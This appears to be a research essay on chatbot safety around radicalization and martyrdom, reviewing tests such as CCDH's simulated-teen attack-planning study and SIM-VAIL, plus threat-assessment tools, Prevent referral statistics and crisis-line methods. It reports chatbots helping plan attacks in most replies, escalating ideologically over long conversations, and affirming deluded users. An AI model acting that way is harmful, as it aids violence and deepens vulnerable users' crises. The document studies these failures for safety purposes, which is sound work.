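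Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that earlier tests rarely used long conversations and focused on people who deliberately ask for extremist material. For Elevate, an AI model plays a user who glorifies an attack, builds a case for violent extremism, or justifies violence as the answer to a grievance. The researchers based the opening messages on open-source intelligence and had them checked for realism by a panel that included practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism. ISD's analysts wrote their own follow-up messages, whereas Elevate simulates the user, which makes the test easier to repeat on new models.

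Mackenzie Rice told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that the team tested 11 chatbots with two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the user mainly wants information, and the chatbot should notice risks that call for a refusal or a partial answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user mainly airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid drawing him further into an ideology. Judging by what is public, Livelsberger and Bartkus used chatbots for exploration, and Chail used his for expression. A chatbot could handle one kind of scenario well and the other poorly, which a single safety score would not show.

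Elevate has three criteria, the most basic being that the chatbot must avoid "ideological escalation". The team developed them in workshops with governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, keeping the points on which participants agreed most. This makes the criteria easier to defend, but also likely to miss any danger that only some participants recognize.

The human judges disagreed too. A chatbot fails a scenario only if most of them fail it, so a conversation that two out of five judges consider dangerous will pass. Rice didn't want to require unanimity, because people differ over what counts as harm when the user is still far from planning an attack. In the ISD study, a reply counted as high-risk if even one of two analysts rated it that way. The failure rates of the two tests therefore can't be compared, even for the same chatbot.

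### Asking for help with an attack

The harshest results come from a test that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran with CNN in late 2025 and published in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old boys on ten popular services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Snapchat's My AI. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that they used 18 scenarios modelled on real types of attack in the United States and Europe, such as school shootings and knife attacks. In each scenario, the researchers sent two messages hinting at violent intent and two asking for help with the violence.

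gentic.news' *AI safety crisis* reports that ten chatbots gave help in about 75% of 720 replies and actively discouraged the user in about 12%. Eight of the ten were willing to help. DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a weapon with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Claude and My AI refused most of the time, but only Claude "reliably discouraged" the user. Each chatbot gave a tenth of the replies, so one that discouraged nearly every user could account for most of the 12%.

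My AI's result shows why discouragement should be scored separately from refusal. A user who gets only a refusal learns that this chatbot won't help him, but hears no reason to give up the idea.

Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* points out that 720 replies is not a large experiment and that every scenario used the same four-message formula. This made the chatbots easy to compare, but it also made the user's intent fairly plain, so someone who hides his intent would probably get help more often. The results may not apply to adults, because companies can set different safeguards for teenagers.

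According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, and Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models. Character.AI replied that its service displays notices that all conversations are fictional. This is a weak answer, since Gemini's reminders about role play apparently did little to stop Gavalas.

CCDH's results seem to contradict ISD's finding that chatbots nearly always argue against violence, probably because ISD's analysts mostly invited the chatbots to agree with them, while CCDH's researchers asked for practical information. A chatbot can condemn violence when asked for its view and still answer a factual question that would help the same user commit it. Other tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks also found many failures. *Guardrails under test* reports that almost a third of replies gave meaningful help in the pilot of Tech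 Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed a later round.

### Longer conversations

In the ISD study, the average risk score of mainstream chatbots' replies rose from 1.6 at the first turn to 2.1 at the tenth. (A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it.) High-risk replies became more frequent from the fourth turn, apart from a dip at the eighth. Nomi's score rose most, by 1.5 points from 1.4. In one conversation, it began by defending feminism and ended with "I will no longer defend feminism." Replika's score rose by 0.8, DeepSeek's by 0.5, ChatGPT's and Meta AI's by 0.3 each, and Grok's by 0.1. Claude's score did not change.

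Some of this rise may have occurred because the analysts could press harder once a chatbot began to give way. Their later messages may have been harder to answer well.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In its test, SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 kinds of user in conversations with nine chatbots. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky, or making an extreme state of mind sound noble. Each kind of user talked to each chatbot three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another AI scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk, from 1 to 10.

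Chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on, and the rise was steepest when the simulated user showed signs of mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe to the end, some worsened gradually, some went wrong almost at once, and some went wrong and then recovered. Each conversation stopped once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had clearly failed. Many of the worst conversations therefore ended early, so the true rise is probably steeper than the measured one. However, the researchers told the simulated users to provoke a failure, which few real users try to do.

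The researchers then took 482 conversations and found the first seriously concerning reply in each, one that scored at least 7. When they replaced the user's message just before it with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply became much safer. Sarai similarly tended to match the mood of whatever Chail had just written.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the user's message the same and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was then safer too, and a modest difference of about 0.4, on what seems to be the ten-point scale, remained over five further turns with no clear sign of fading. The experiment shows that one bad reply makes later bad replies more likely, which neither the ISD study nor the court cases could establish. If a company catches the first bad reply before the user sees it, later replies should be safer too.

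"Clinically validated" is a generous description. Twenty-seven clinicians rated 488 exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the AI judge's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between one clinician and another. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a clinician, but the clinicians didn't agree closely on what a bad reply looked like.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the researchers retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in those roles, and its score rose to 1.9. That was still the lowest score, but the other chatbots' scores came from Claude, so the check doesn't fully rule out bias towards Claude. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

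Grok 4 had the worst score of the nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL, although it came second in the ISD study. The results may differ because the two teams accessed the model differently, since SIM-VAIL used the developer interface rather than the consumer app. A chatbot may also argue well against hatred but still go along with a manic or deluded user. Someone who has a cause and is also losing touch with reality, as Chail may have been, needs a chatbot that can argue against hatred and avoid going along with delusions.

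Nobody has established why safeguards weaken. Dukić and colleagues suggest that early objections lose their influence as more text follows them, or that training for user satisfaction gradually outweighs the safeguards. The SIM-VAIL experiment indicates that a chatbot's own earlier replies also contribute. Models may also become less reliable over several turns, whatever the subject. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, cite research in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse on ordinary tasks when instructions came in several messages instead of one.

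All of these tests are short compared with the conversations that ended badly. A ten-turn test has twenty messages, a small fraction of what Gavalas and Gemini exchanged in an average day. Risk might level off or keep rising after the tenth turn, and a chatbot that responds safely for ten turns may not do so for a thousand.

### What the scores leave out

These tests all score chatbots' replies without measuring how the replies affect people. A reader may be unmoved by a reply rated high-risk, or may find a reply with a perfect score preachy and switch to a chatbot that agrees with him. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how conversations about extremist topics affect what people do.

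The ISD messages are also about hatred, not a wish to die. The closest is from a user who wants to stop "white genocide" and writes, "I don't want to be remembered as a coward." Under significance quest theory, that sentence would matter because he is worried about his honour and sees action as the way to save it. But none of the opening messages mentions dying, so the scores can't show whether a chatbot would notice if he expected to die.

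In SIM-VAIL, chatbots did more to enable self-harm when a simulated depressed user wanted his suffering to sound noble than they did with other depressed users. This comes closer to martyrdom, but these users had no cause to suffer for, and the researchers scored harm to self and harm to others separately. After adjusting for a conversation's overall risk, they found that the two kinds of harm tended to occur in different conversations. This could mean that the two rarely go together, or only that no simulated user had a reason to bring up both.

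None of these tests is built around a user who wants both to kill and to die. ImpactBench is much broader, with 809 measures of how chatbots affect people, but its summary figures don't show how chatbots respond to such a user. The ten models tested avoided the harm in question 53.1% of the time, across subjects ranging from physical safety to learning and careers. A company's chatbot could therefore score well on tests about hatred, attack planning and suicide without anyone having checked how it would respond to someone like Chail.

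Because SIM-VAIL tested models through the developers' interface, it also left out much of what may surround a model in a consumer product, such as stored memories, a company's own instructions and extra safety filters. Filters and helpline banners might make the product safer than it appeared in the test, and memory might make it less safe.

The ISD and CCDH tests included no harmless users for comparison, so a chatbot that treated every angry person as an extremist could have scored well on both. Weilnhammer and colleagues did simulate healthy users, who received fewer concerning replies than the vulnerable ones, but they checked for harmful replies, not needless suspicion.

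## How can a system tell danger from ordinary talk about martyrdom, and how often will it be wrong?

Threat assessors, the police officers and psychologists who judge whether somebody is likely to attack, usually open a file after someone who knows the person has become worried about him. They can phone his mother, ask his former employer why he left and find out whether he has bought a weapon. A chatbot has only what the user types, and nearly all of its users are harmless.

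### The signs that professionals use

Assessors look for warning behaviors, changes in conduct that they treat as signs of rising risk. The best-known list for lone attackers is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, developed by the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy. It has eight warning behaviors, which call for prompt action, and ten longer-term characteristics, which on their own call for monitoring.

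| Warning behavior | What it means | Can a chatbot see it in text? |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | Yes, if the user tells the chatbot |
| Last resort | Believing that violence is the only option left and must come soon | Often |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as the heir of past attackers | Often |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, at the expense of work and friends | The preoccupation, but seldom what it has cost him |
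| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | The questions, but not the purchases or visits |
| Energy burst | A rise in activity related to the target | Partly, since most of it happens elsewhere |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | Only if he drafts or mentions it |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, often to test himself | Only if he mentions it |

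Leakage, identification and last-resort thinking are the most useful signs for a chatbot because people express them in words. Waiting for an open threat would be a mistake, because only about one in five lone-actor terrorists threatened the target or the police beforehand, according to *Preventing single actor extremist attacks*, a Blue Line article for Canadian police. The article also describes last-resort thinking as a frequent sign of desperation, so a kind reply may be appropriate even when the danger is real.

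Fixation is easier to misread. Assessors use the term for a preoccupation that is causing someone to lose a job or friends, but a doctoral student writing about the Crusades might discuss holy war with a chatbot for six hours a day and be doing very well.

The longer-term characteristics include a grievance mixed with moral outrage, a thwarted career, a failure to form lasting intimate relationships and a history of criminal violence. Users tell chatbots about such things, perhaps more readily than they would tell a colleague, but the chatbot can't verify what they say. Chail told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, which was clear leakage. But a reader of his chats would have known about his rejected job applications, his lies to his family and the crossbow he had bought only if he mentioned them.

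Suicide screens suit a chatbot better because they consist of questions. The widely used Columbia scale asks whether the person has wished to be dead, has thought of killing themselves, has considered how, intends to act and has worked out a plan. It also asks about past attempts and preparations. Clinicians then ask whether the person has access to the means and when they might act. A chatbot can ask about everything except the means, where a careless question could suggest a method. The chatbot also depends on honest answers from people who may not count martyrdom as suicide.

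### How well the signs predict

In Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, Meloy describes the TRAP-18 as the most scientifically validated tool of its kind. Trained users usually agree on which signs are present, and he reports that the tool can distinguish attackers from people who did not attack. But all the studies published up to 2022 applied it after the event, so they have the same hindsight problem as the data on mass shooters. One of the newer studies traced the order in which the signs appeared in 125 lone-actor terrorists, but a sample of terrorists can't show how many other people go through the same sequence and then lose interest.

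Even a perfect study of that kind wouldn't justify turning the list into an automatic score. The tool's publisher, MHS, warns in *TRAP-18* that it has no norms and that users should not count the signs to set a level of risk. A trained assessor has to make that judgment. A classifier that counted leakage, fixation and identification and raised an alarm at three would be doing what the publisher warns against. Clesle et al. (2024), who reviewed the main instruments for violent extremism, describe them as aids for standardizing risk profiles and deciding where scarce resources should go. They help police choose among people who have already come to their attention, which is much easier than finding those people in a population of a billion.

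Researchers have been trying to predict suicide for longer than they have been trying to predict terrorism, with poor results. In 2017 the psychologist Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from five decades and found that the known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and acts only slightly better than chance. That same year, Gregory Carter and colleagues pooled studies of the instruments clinicians use to rate suicide risk. About 5.5% of the patients rated high-risk went on to die by suicide. Most of these patients were already in psychiatric care or had been treated for self-harm, so a high-risk rating was far more likely to be correct than one from a chatbot would be. Under Britain's health service guidelines, clinicians should now not use risk scales to predict suicide.

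Screening questions are still useful because they can show that someone is in distress now, which is reason enough to offer help, whether or not that person would have died by suicide. Predictions fail mainly when clinicians use them to decide who can go without care. The same is true of predicting violence, except that a wrong prediction can also send the police to someone's home.

### Harmless talk that looks the same

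Martyrdom is an ordinary subject in most of the large religions. Every year, Shia Muslims mourn Husayn, the Prophet's grandson, who died at Karbala in 680, and they often weep and recite poems about wishing they had died beside him. Catholics keep feast days for martyrs. The Jewish service for Yom Kippur includes a lament for ten rabbis whom the Romans killed, and Sikhs remember those who gave their heads for the faith in their daily prayer. In a well-known saying, Muhammad promises that whoever sincerely asks God for martyrdom will receive a martyr's rank, even if he dies in bed. A user who asks a chatbot to help him word that prayer may have no intention of violence.

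People also use the word "martyr" for those who did not choose to die. Many Muslims use it for people who drown or die in an epidemic, and Palestinian families use it for children killed in air strikes. Turkey officially uses it for soldiers who die in service. A mother who tells a chatbot that her son is a martyr most likely means that he has died.

People who aren't planning violence also say things that closely match the warning behaviors. A soldier writes a letter for his wife to open if he doesn't come back, and it reads like a farewell. A novelist needs a convincing speech for a bomber. A historian asks what kamikaze pilots wrote to their parents, and a trainee counter-terrorism officer asks why a particular killer has admirers. Teenagers joke about all of these subjects. A hunger striker is the hardest case because he may die soon, by his own decision and for a cause, and he needs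 a doctor even though he threatens nobody.

Unlike these users, a dangerous one usually describes a future act of his own that would hurt someone else. The mourner writes about the past, the novelist about an invented person and the hunger striker about his own body. A chatbot can often find out which case it is dealing with by asking one friendly question ("Is this for something you're writing?"), though a person with a plan could lie. The other clue is change over time. If a man starts praying for martyrdom in the week he loses his job and stops speaking to his brother, the prayer may be a warning sign, whereas for a man who has always prayed this way it is part of his religion.

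### Errors that models make

A language model may be worse than a person at drawing these distinctions, because it learned from text that links some groups with violence. In 2021, Abubakar Abid and two colleagues asked GPT-3, a predecessor of today's ChatGPT models, to finish the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a". Of 100 completions, 66 involved violence, far more than when the sentence was about Christians. Adding flattering adjectives about Muslims reduced the number to 20, still higher than for Christians.

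GPT-3 is now very old, and a model that writes biased stories is not necessarily a biased classifier. A company could run a more useful test by taking real prayers and laments, changing only the religion, and counting how often its system flags each version. A classifier that had learned to associate danger with Arabic religious words would probably flag mourners who use them and miss a man like Guy Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in California because he objected to people being born.

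*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) offers some evidence on how models judge extremist text. It examines how much extremist writing there is in Dolma, a large public collection of text for training AI. Several models picked out the extremist documents from a random sample of 200,000, and GPT-4o mini checked the results. Mattheis, who studies extremism, then read 30 texts that both Google's Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had called extremist, and agreed that 10 were.

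| What the expert found | Texts |
|---|---|
| Extremist | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 6 |
| News about extremism or terrorism | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 4 |
| Local politics that she could not classify without more context | 4 |
| An attempt to make extreme ideas seem normal | 1 |
| Criticism of extremism | 1 |

Most of the 20 disputed texts were unpleasant, so "false alarm" overstates the models' error a little. But five were news or criticism, and the models flagged them for their subject without accounting for the writer's attitude to it. The same error would affect a historian or a journalist. The definition of extremism may also matter. The expert agreed with Gemma on five of ten texts when it used the British government's definition, and on two of ten when it used one that stresses hostility between groups, though with samples this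 small the gap could be luck. None of the 30 texts was jihadist, so the study can't show how these models would treat Muslim devotion.

Models can also miss danger expressed in coded language. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) examined slang from two forums, the white-supremacist Stormfront and one for incels, men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Specialists in the two groups' language judged 3,050 words from each forum, and seven models tried to identify the in-group slang. The best model scored 64% for Stormfront and 80% for the incel forum, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. In one incel post, a model translated a term for suicide as forming romantic relationships and a phrase for mass murder as emotional distress, an error that would lead a chatbot to mistake a user's plan for a complaint about dating.

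Context greatly improved the models' definitions of slang. A model given an incel term defined it correctly 44.7% of the time with no context and 90.3% of the time with ten example posts. Context was less help in deciding whether a word was slang, because the models found more of the real slang but also flagged more ordinary words. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better. Such slang will still be a problem for them because it changes quickly and developers often filter toxic text out of training data.

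Even a system that knew the slang couldn't tell from it alone whether a user was dangerous. The specialists judged whether a word suggested that the writer belonged to the group, but most members attack nobody, and they use the same vocabulary to advise one another on exercise.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that a company solved most of these problems and built a very good classifier. It would still be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged, because attackers are so rare. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who really are dangerous, is

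sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of all users who are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous users whom the system flags, and f is the share of harmless users whom it flags by mistake.

The rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A hypothetical service has 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI reported in September 2026, and one user in a million is moving toward an attack. Its classifier catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second review keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

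| Stage | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 1,080 | about 1,200,000 | 0.09% |
| After a second review | 972 | about 60,000 | 1.6% |

The classifier in this example correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users, but for each dangerous user it flags, it also flags about 1,100 harmless ones (false positives). For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in a million. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, the second review would take 200,000 hours a week, the full working time of 5,000 people. After that review, about 62 harmless users would still be flagged for each dangerous one, and the two stages together would have missed 228 of the 1,200 dangerous users.

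Most alarms would still be false even if attackers were ten times as common, at one user in 100,000. The positive predictive value would then be about 0.9% after the classifier and 14% after the second review.

The second review may also be weaker than the table suggests, because the 5% figure assumes that the reviewer can recognize most of the classifier's mistakes. A second model trained on similar text may well make the same ones. In Nikolaev and Mattheis's study, GPT-4o mini had already approved all 30 texts, including the news reports. A person who can read the whole conversation should do better, and someone who knows Shia mourning poetry should be better still at judging that poetry.

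What a company can reasonably do in response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A response is worthwhile if it helps a dangerous user more than it harms all the harmless users who also get it, of whom there are about 1,100 immediately after the classifier. A friendly question or a longer, more careful reply does each of them very little harm, and some will welcome it because they are grieving or frightened. The best early responses would suit the user even if he were harmless. For example, a chatbot can ask a mourner how he is coping without harming him, but he would have good reason to be offended if it asked about his plans for violence.

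On these figures, a company that closed accounts on the classifier's result alone would shut out 1.2 million harmless people a week, and a police report can do far more damage than a closed account. Both measures need a different kind of evidence, such as a named target, a date or a preparation that the user describes. Those details are much rarer in harmless talk than the word "martyr", so they can raise the odds that a user is dangerous in a way that another general check can't.

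### What happened when teachers did the screening

Britain's Prevent programme does this kind of screening on a large scale. It obliges schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies to look out for people who might be drawn into terrorism. Staff who are worried about someone can make a Prevent referral to the police without the person's agreement. Specialist officers assess the referral and may pass it to a Channel panel, a local group that includes teachers, health workers and police. If the panel adopts the case, it offers support such as mentoring, which the person can refuse.

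*'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) reports a record 10,293 Prevent referrals in England and Wales in the year to September 2025. Panels discussed 2,159 of them and adopted 1,810, according to ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*. Of the people in adopted cases, 56% agreed to support, so roughly one Prevent referral in ten ended with somebody accepting help.

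Whether that is a high error rate depends on what counts as a correct referral. GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says* cites an independent commission's finding that more than 90% of 58,000 people referred since 2015 raised no counter-terrorism concern. The commission probably treated everyone Channel had not adopted as harmless, because until 2024 the official figures counted about 9% as adopted. Those figures included people only after they had consented, so people who refused support would be in the harmless group. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) shows that in the year to March 2025 police directed half of all cases to other services, mostly schools, health services and councils. Many of these people had problems unrelated to terrorism.

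If a hit means a future terrorist, though, the rate is close to zero. Anderson (2025), writing as the programme's interim commissioner, said in *Lessons for Prevent* that only a tiny proportion of those referred will ever engage in terrorism, and that we can tell which ones only in hindsight. He also stressed that people can hold hateful views, or want a caliphate, and still refuse to hurt anybody. Nor does a panel's decision to adopt a case prove danger, since panels adopt some cases only to find out more.

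Prevent still does far better than the imaginary classifier, probably because teachers know their pupils. They also report people much less often. England and Wales have about 62 million people, so a year's referrals amount to about one person in 6,000. The classifier would flag one harmless user in 1,000 every week. If 30 million people in Britain used a chatbot with this classifier, it would produce 30,000 false alarms a week, nearly three times the number of Prevent referrals in a record year. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) says that officials are working with technology companies to find people at risk online and refer them to Prevent. Unless those companies flag very few people, the officers who assess the cases could not keep up.

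The panels that assess radicalisation referrals are already struggling. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (November 2026) found that they were discussing more borderline cases, with a growing risk that different councils would decide them differently. More than half of referrals involve no identified ideology, and panels adopt only 7% of those. Autism is on record for 18% of everyone referred, while Local Government Lawyer puts its prevalence among schoolchildren at about 3%. Some autistic pupils may in fact be more exposed to recruiters. But an intense interest in one subject is common in autism, and a nervous teacher could easily mistake it for fixation. The same pupil might talk for hours to a chatbot, which could make the same mistake.

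### Chilled speech

Campaigners say that Prevent discourages free speech. Prevent Watch (2025), a group that supports people affected by the programme, says it leads to surveillance of lawful expression and stigmatizes Muslims. In the year to March 2025, panels adopted about 34% of the cases referred for extreme right-wing concerns and 26% of those referred for Islamist ones. The Islamist rate may be lower because teachers are quicker to report Muslims on weak evidence, because police take over more of the serious Islamist cases before they reach a panel, or both.

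The government replies that a referral is a form of safeguarding. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) says it doesn't lead to a criminal record, and Anderson adds that taking part in Channel doesn't appear on background checks and shouldn't normally affect a career. This only partly answers the worst fears. Police keep the data for six years after closing a case, so a 12-year-old whom a teacher reports by mistake will be on file until he is about 18, and the authorities may share Prevent information with the security service MI5 where the law allows.

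Neither side has measured what people have stopped saying. More universities have reported cancelling events because of extremist views, according to Times Higher Education's *Rise in right-wing extremism drives up counter-terror referrals* (2026), but these reports don't count students who decided not to ask a question. A change in who makes referrals is another possible sign. In the year to March 2025, referrals from friends and family fell by 7% and those from the wider community by 25%, while referrals from every other source rose. The fall may have nothing to do with trust, but if trust is the reason, Prevent is losing the informants who know most about a person's life.

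A chatbot company has more to lose than a school does if people fear being reported. Pupils have to attend school whatever they think of its reporting duties, but a chatbot user who believes that a dark remark will bring the police can stop making such remarks or move to a chatbot that doesn't check conversations. The people most likely to do so include those the company most needs to hear from.

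### The attacker whom Prevent turned away

In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in the north-west of England. The attack is the best-documented recent failure of a system for spotting danger early, though it was not violent self-sacrifice, because he had no clear cause. His schools had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and police rejected all three referrals. According to The Political Quarterly, the first came after he admitted taking a knife to his former school many times, intending to stab someone.

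Non-specialists noticed him, but specialists turned him away at what the base-rate example would call the second review, which was meant to improve on the first. In *The Southport Inquiry*, her statement to Parliament, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said officers did so because he had no fixed ideology, contrary to their own guidance. They also looked at each referral separately. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026) concludes that all three referrals should have gone to a panel. Prevent Watch's *Prevent Learning Review* disputes that the missing panel left him without oversight, and several other agencies did know him. Anderson also accepts that Prevent can't guarantee success. The man who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021 had entered Channel as a schoolboy, hidden his beliefs at his only meeting with a mentor, and then dropped out of sight.

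Agencies often failed to pass on or read information about the Southport attacker. He had called the bombing of a concert in Manchester a "good battle" in June 2019, but his school told nobody else until December. One school sent his records to the next, where nobody opened them until after the attack. In March 2022 police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The Inquiry believes that officers with a reasonable grasp of his history would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have found evidence of what he was preparing. Staff also tended to attribute his violence to autism. The Inquiry calls this superficial, while insisting that nobody should associate autism in general with violence.

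The attack changed how people used Prevent. Referrals rose by 27% in the year to March 2025, and the share that needed no further action went from 19% to 30%, according to figures the minister Dan Jarvis gave Parliament (*Counter-terrorism*, 2026). That share includes some people whom police considered too dangerous for Prevent, although his table lists them all as not at risk of radicalization. A new recording system may explain part of the rise, but one would also expect a rise when a famous mistake makes everybody more cautious. A chatbot company would probably react in the same way after an attack by one of its users.

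The government has since required a senior officer to approve closing any repeat referral, so that someone considers the signs together. Chatbot companies could do the same using short safety notes about earlier conversations, which OpenAI now keeps. This works only if the signs are separate pieces of evidence. They were in the Southport case, since he had carried knives, attacked a pupil and praised a bombing on different occasions in front of different people. But a classifier that wrongly flags Shia laments will flag them again the next evening, and by the end of the mourning season a devout user could have thirty alarms on his account, all from the same mistake.

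## What do crisis lines do, and does it work?

Crisis line counsellors ask every caller about suicide, so they don't have to work out first which callers look dangerous. A caller who isn't suicidal says so and the conversation moves on. The main American service, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, is a network of more than 200 local centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. It had a ten-digit number until July 2022. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that by March 2026 it was receiving nearly 50% more contacts than two years earlier. But when Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University asked adults under 50 where they might look for support, far more named generative AI than 988, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*.

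### The course of a call

The counsellor begins by listening and trying to win the caller's trust. 988 Lifeline's guide to its *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) tells counsellors to ask, within about five minutes or five to seven chat messages, whether the caller has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether he has done anything to harm himself today. A caller who has already harmed himself may need an ambulance.

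If a caller has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor explores how much he wants to die, whether he intends to act, whether he is able to, and what holds him back. Most such callers have reasons both to live and to die. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 people who had called while suicidal. Looking back, 17% said they had definitely wanted to die, 12% said they had definitely wanted to live, and the rest were somewhere in between. The counsellor therefore seldom has to supply a reason to live, and can ask what has kept the caller alive so far.

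The network's earlier standards for assessing risk counted core beliefs and a sense of purpose among the things that protect a caller (Joiner, 2007). But for a man who thinks that God or his people require his death, these may be his reasons to die. If he says that his faith keeps him going, the counsellor would need to ask what he thinks it requires of him.

Next, the counsellor judges how soon the caller might act. 988 counsellors treat a risk as imminent if they believe the caller will probably kill or seriously harm himself very soon unless somebody steps in. Risk scales are poor at predicting who will die over the following months, but the counsellor only has to judge the next few hours and can ask the caller directly.

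The counsellor and the caller then agree on a safety plan for the next crisis. It lists the signs that a crisis is building, things the caller can do alone, distractions, friends he could ask for help, professionals he could ring, and ways to make his surroundings safer. The last item usually means putting whatever he might use out of easy reach, for example by asking a relative to keep it for a few weeks. This helps because the strongest urge to die often passes before someone finds another way.

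In 2006 the Israeli army began making soldiers leave their rifles on base when they went home at weekends. Gad Lubin and colleagues reported in 2010 that suicides had fallen by about 40%, mostly at weekends. The weekday rate hardly changed, so few soldiers seem to have waited until they were back on base. Distance from a weapon also protects other people, and a counsellor can suggest it without knowing whom the caller is most likely to hurt.

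At the end, the counsellor may offer to call back over the following days.

### Why counsellors ask directly

Distressed people often don't mention suicide unless somebody asks. For *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007) followed up 801 people who had seemed to be calling about crises other than suicide. Joiner reports that 52 of them had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and only 27 of those said they had told the counsellor. The centres had not assessed these callers for suicide risk, although the callers were more distressed than the rest.

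People have long worried that asking someone about suicide might plant the idea. In a trial published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues randomly assigned 2,342 pupils at six high schools in New York State to a questionnaire with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the pupils who had answered those questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Among pupils who had attempted suicide before, those who had answered them seemed slightly less suicidal. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014, and none showed a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after participants were asked about suicide.

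This is good evidence on suicide, but it doesn't cover questions about killing other people. These questions probably don't plant the idea either, though an innocent person is more likely to be offended by them.

### What callers report afterwards

Gould, of Columbia University, led all the studies in the table below. In the earliest, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007), callers rated their own state at the start and end of the call. The study of follow-up calls is *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues).

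| Service and year of publication | Who took part | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, 2007 | 1,085 suicidal callers, 380 of them again within three weeks | Less intent to die by the end of the call, but 43% had suicidal thoughts again later |
| Follow-up calls, 2018 | Suicidal callers from six centres | 80% of those interviewed said the follow-up stopped them from killing themselves |
| Online chat, 2021 | Users surveyed before and after the chat | Two thirds of suicidal users found it helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal |
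| Text, 2022 | Users surveyed afterwards | Nearly 90% found it helpful, and nearly half of suicidal users felt less suicidal |
| Phone, 2025 | 437 suicidal callers, about 13 days later on average | 98% said the call helped and 88% that it stopped them from killing themselves, but 41% had had suicidal thoughts since |

The 88% is almost certainly too high as an estimate of suicides prevented. In the same interviews, 111 callers said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts at the time of the call. Only 51 people said the call hadn't stopped them or that the question didn't apply. More than 50 callers must therefore have credited the call with preventing a suicide they had thought very unlikely, probably out of gratitude.

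The sample also left out the most urgent cases, because counsellors did not approach callers who needed emergency services. Of those they did approach, 23% declined to be contacted. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* suggests how much such surveys may overstate a service's benefits. In its survey, 83% of 259 suicidal users said they felt better after contact with a counsellor, but counsellors who rated 4,573 conversations thought the user felt better in 56% of them.

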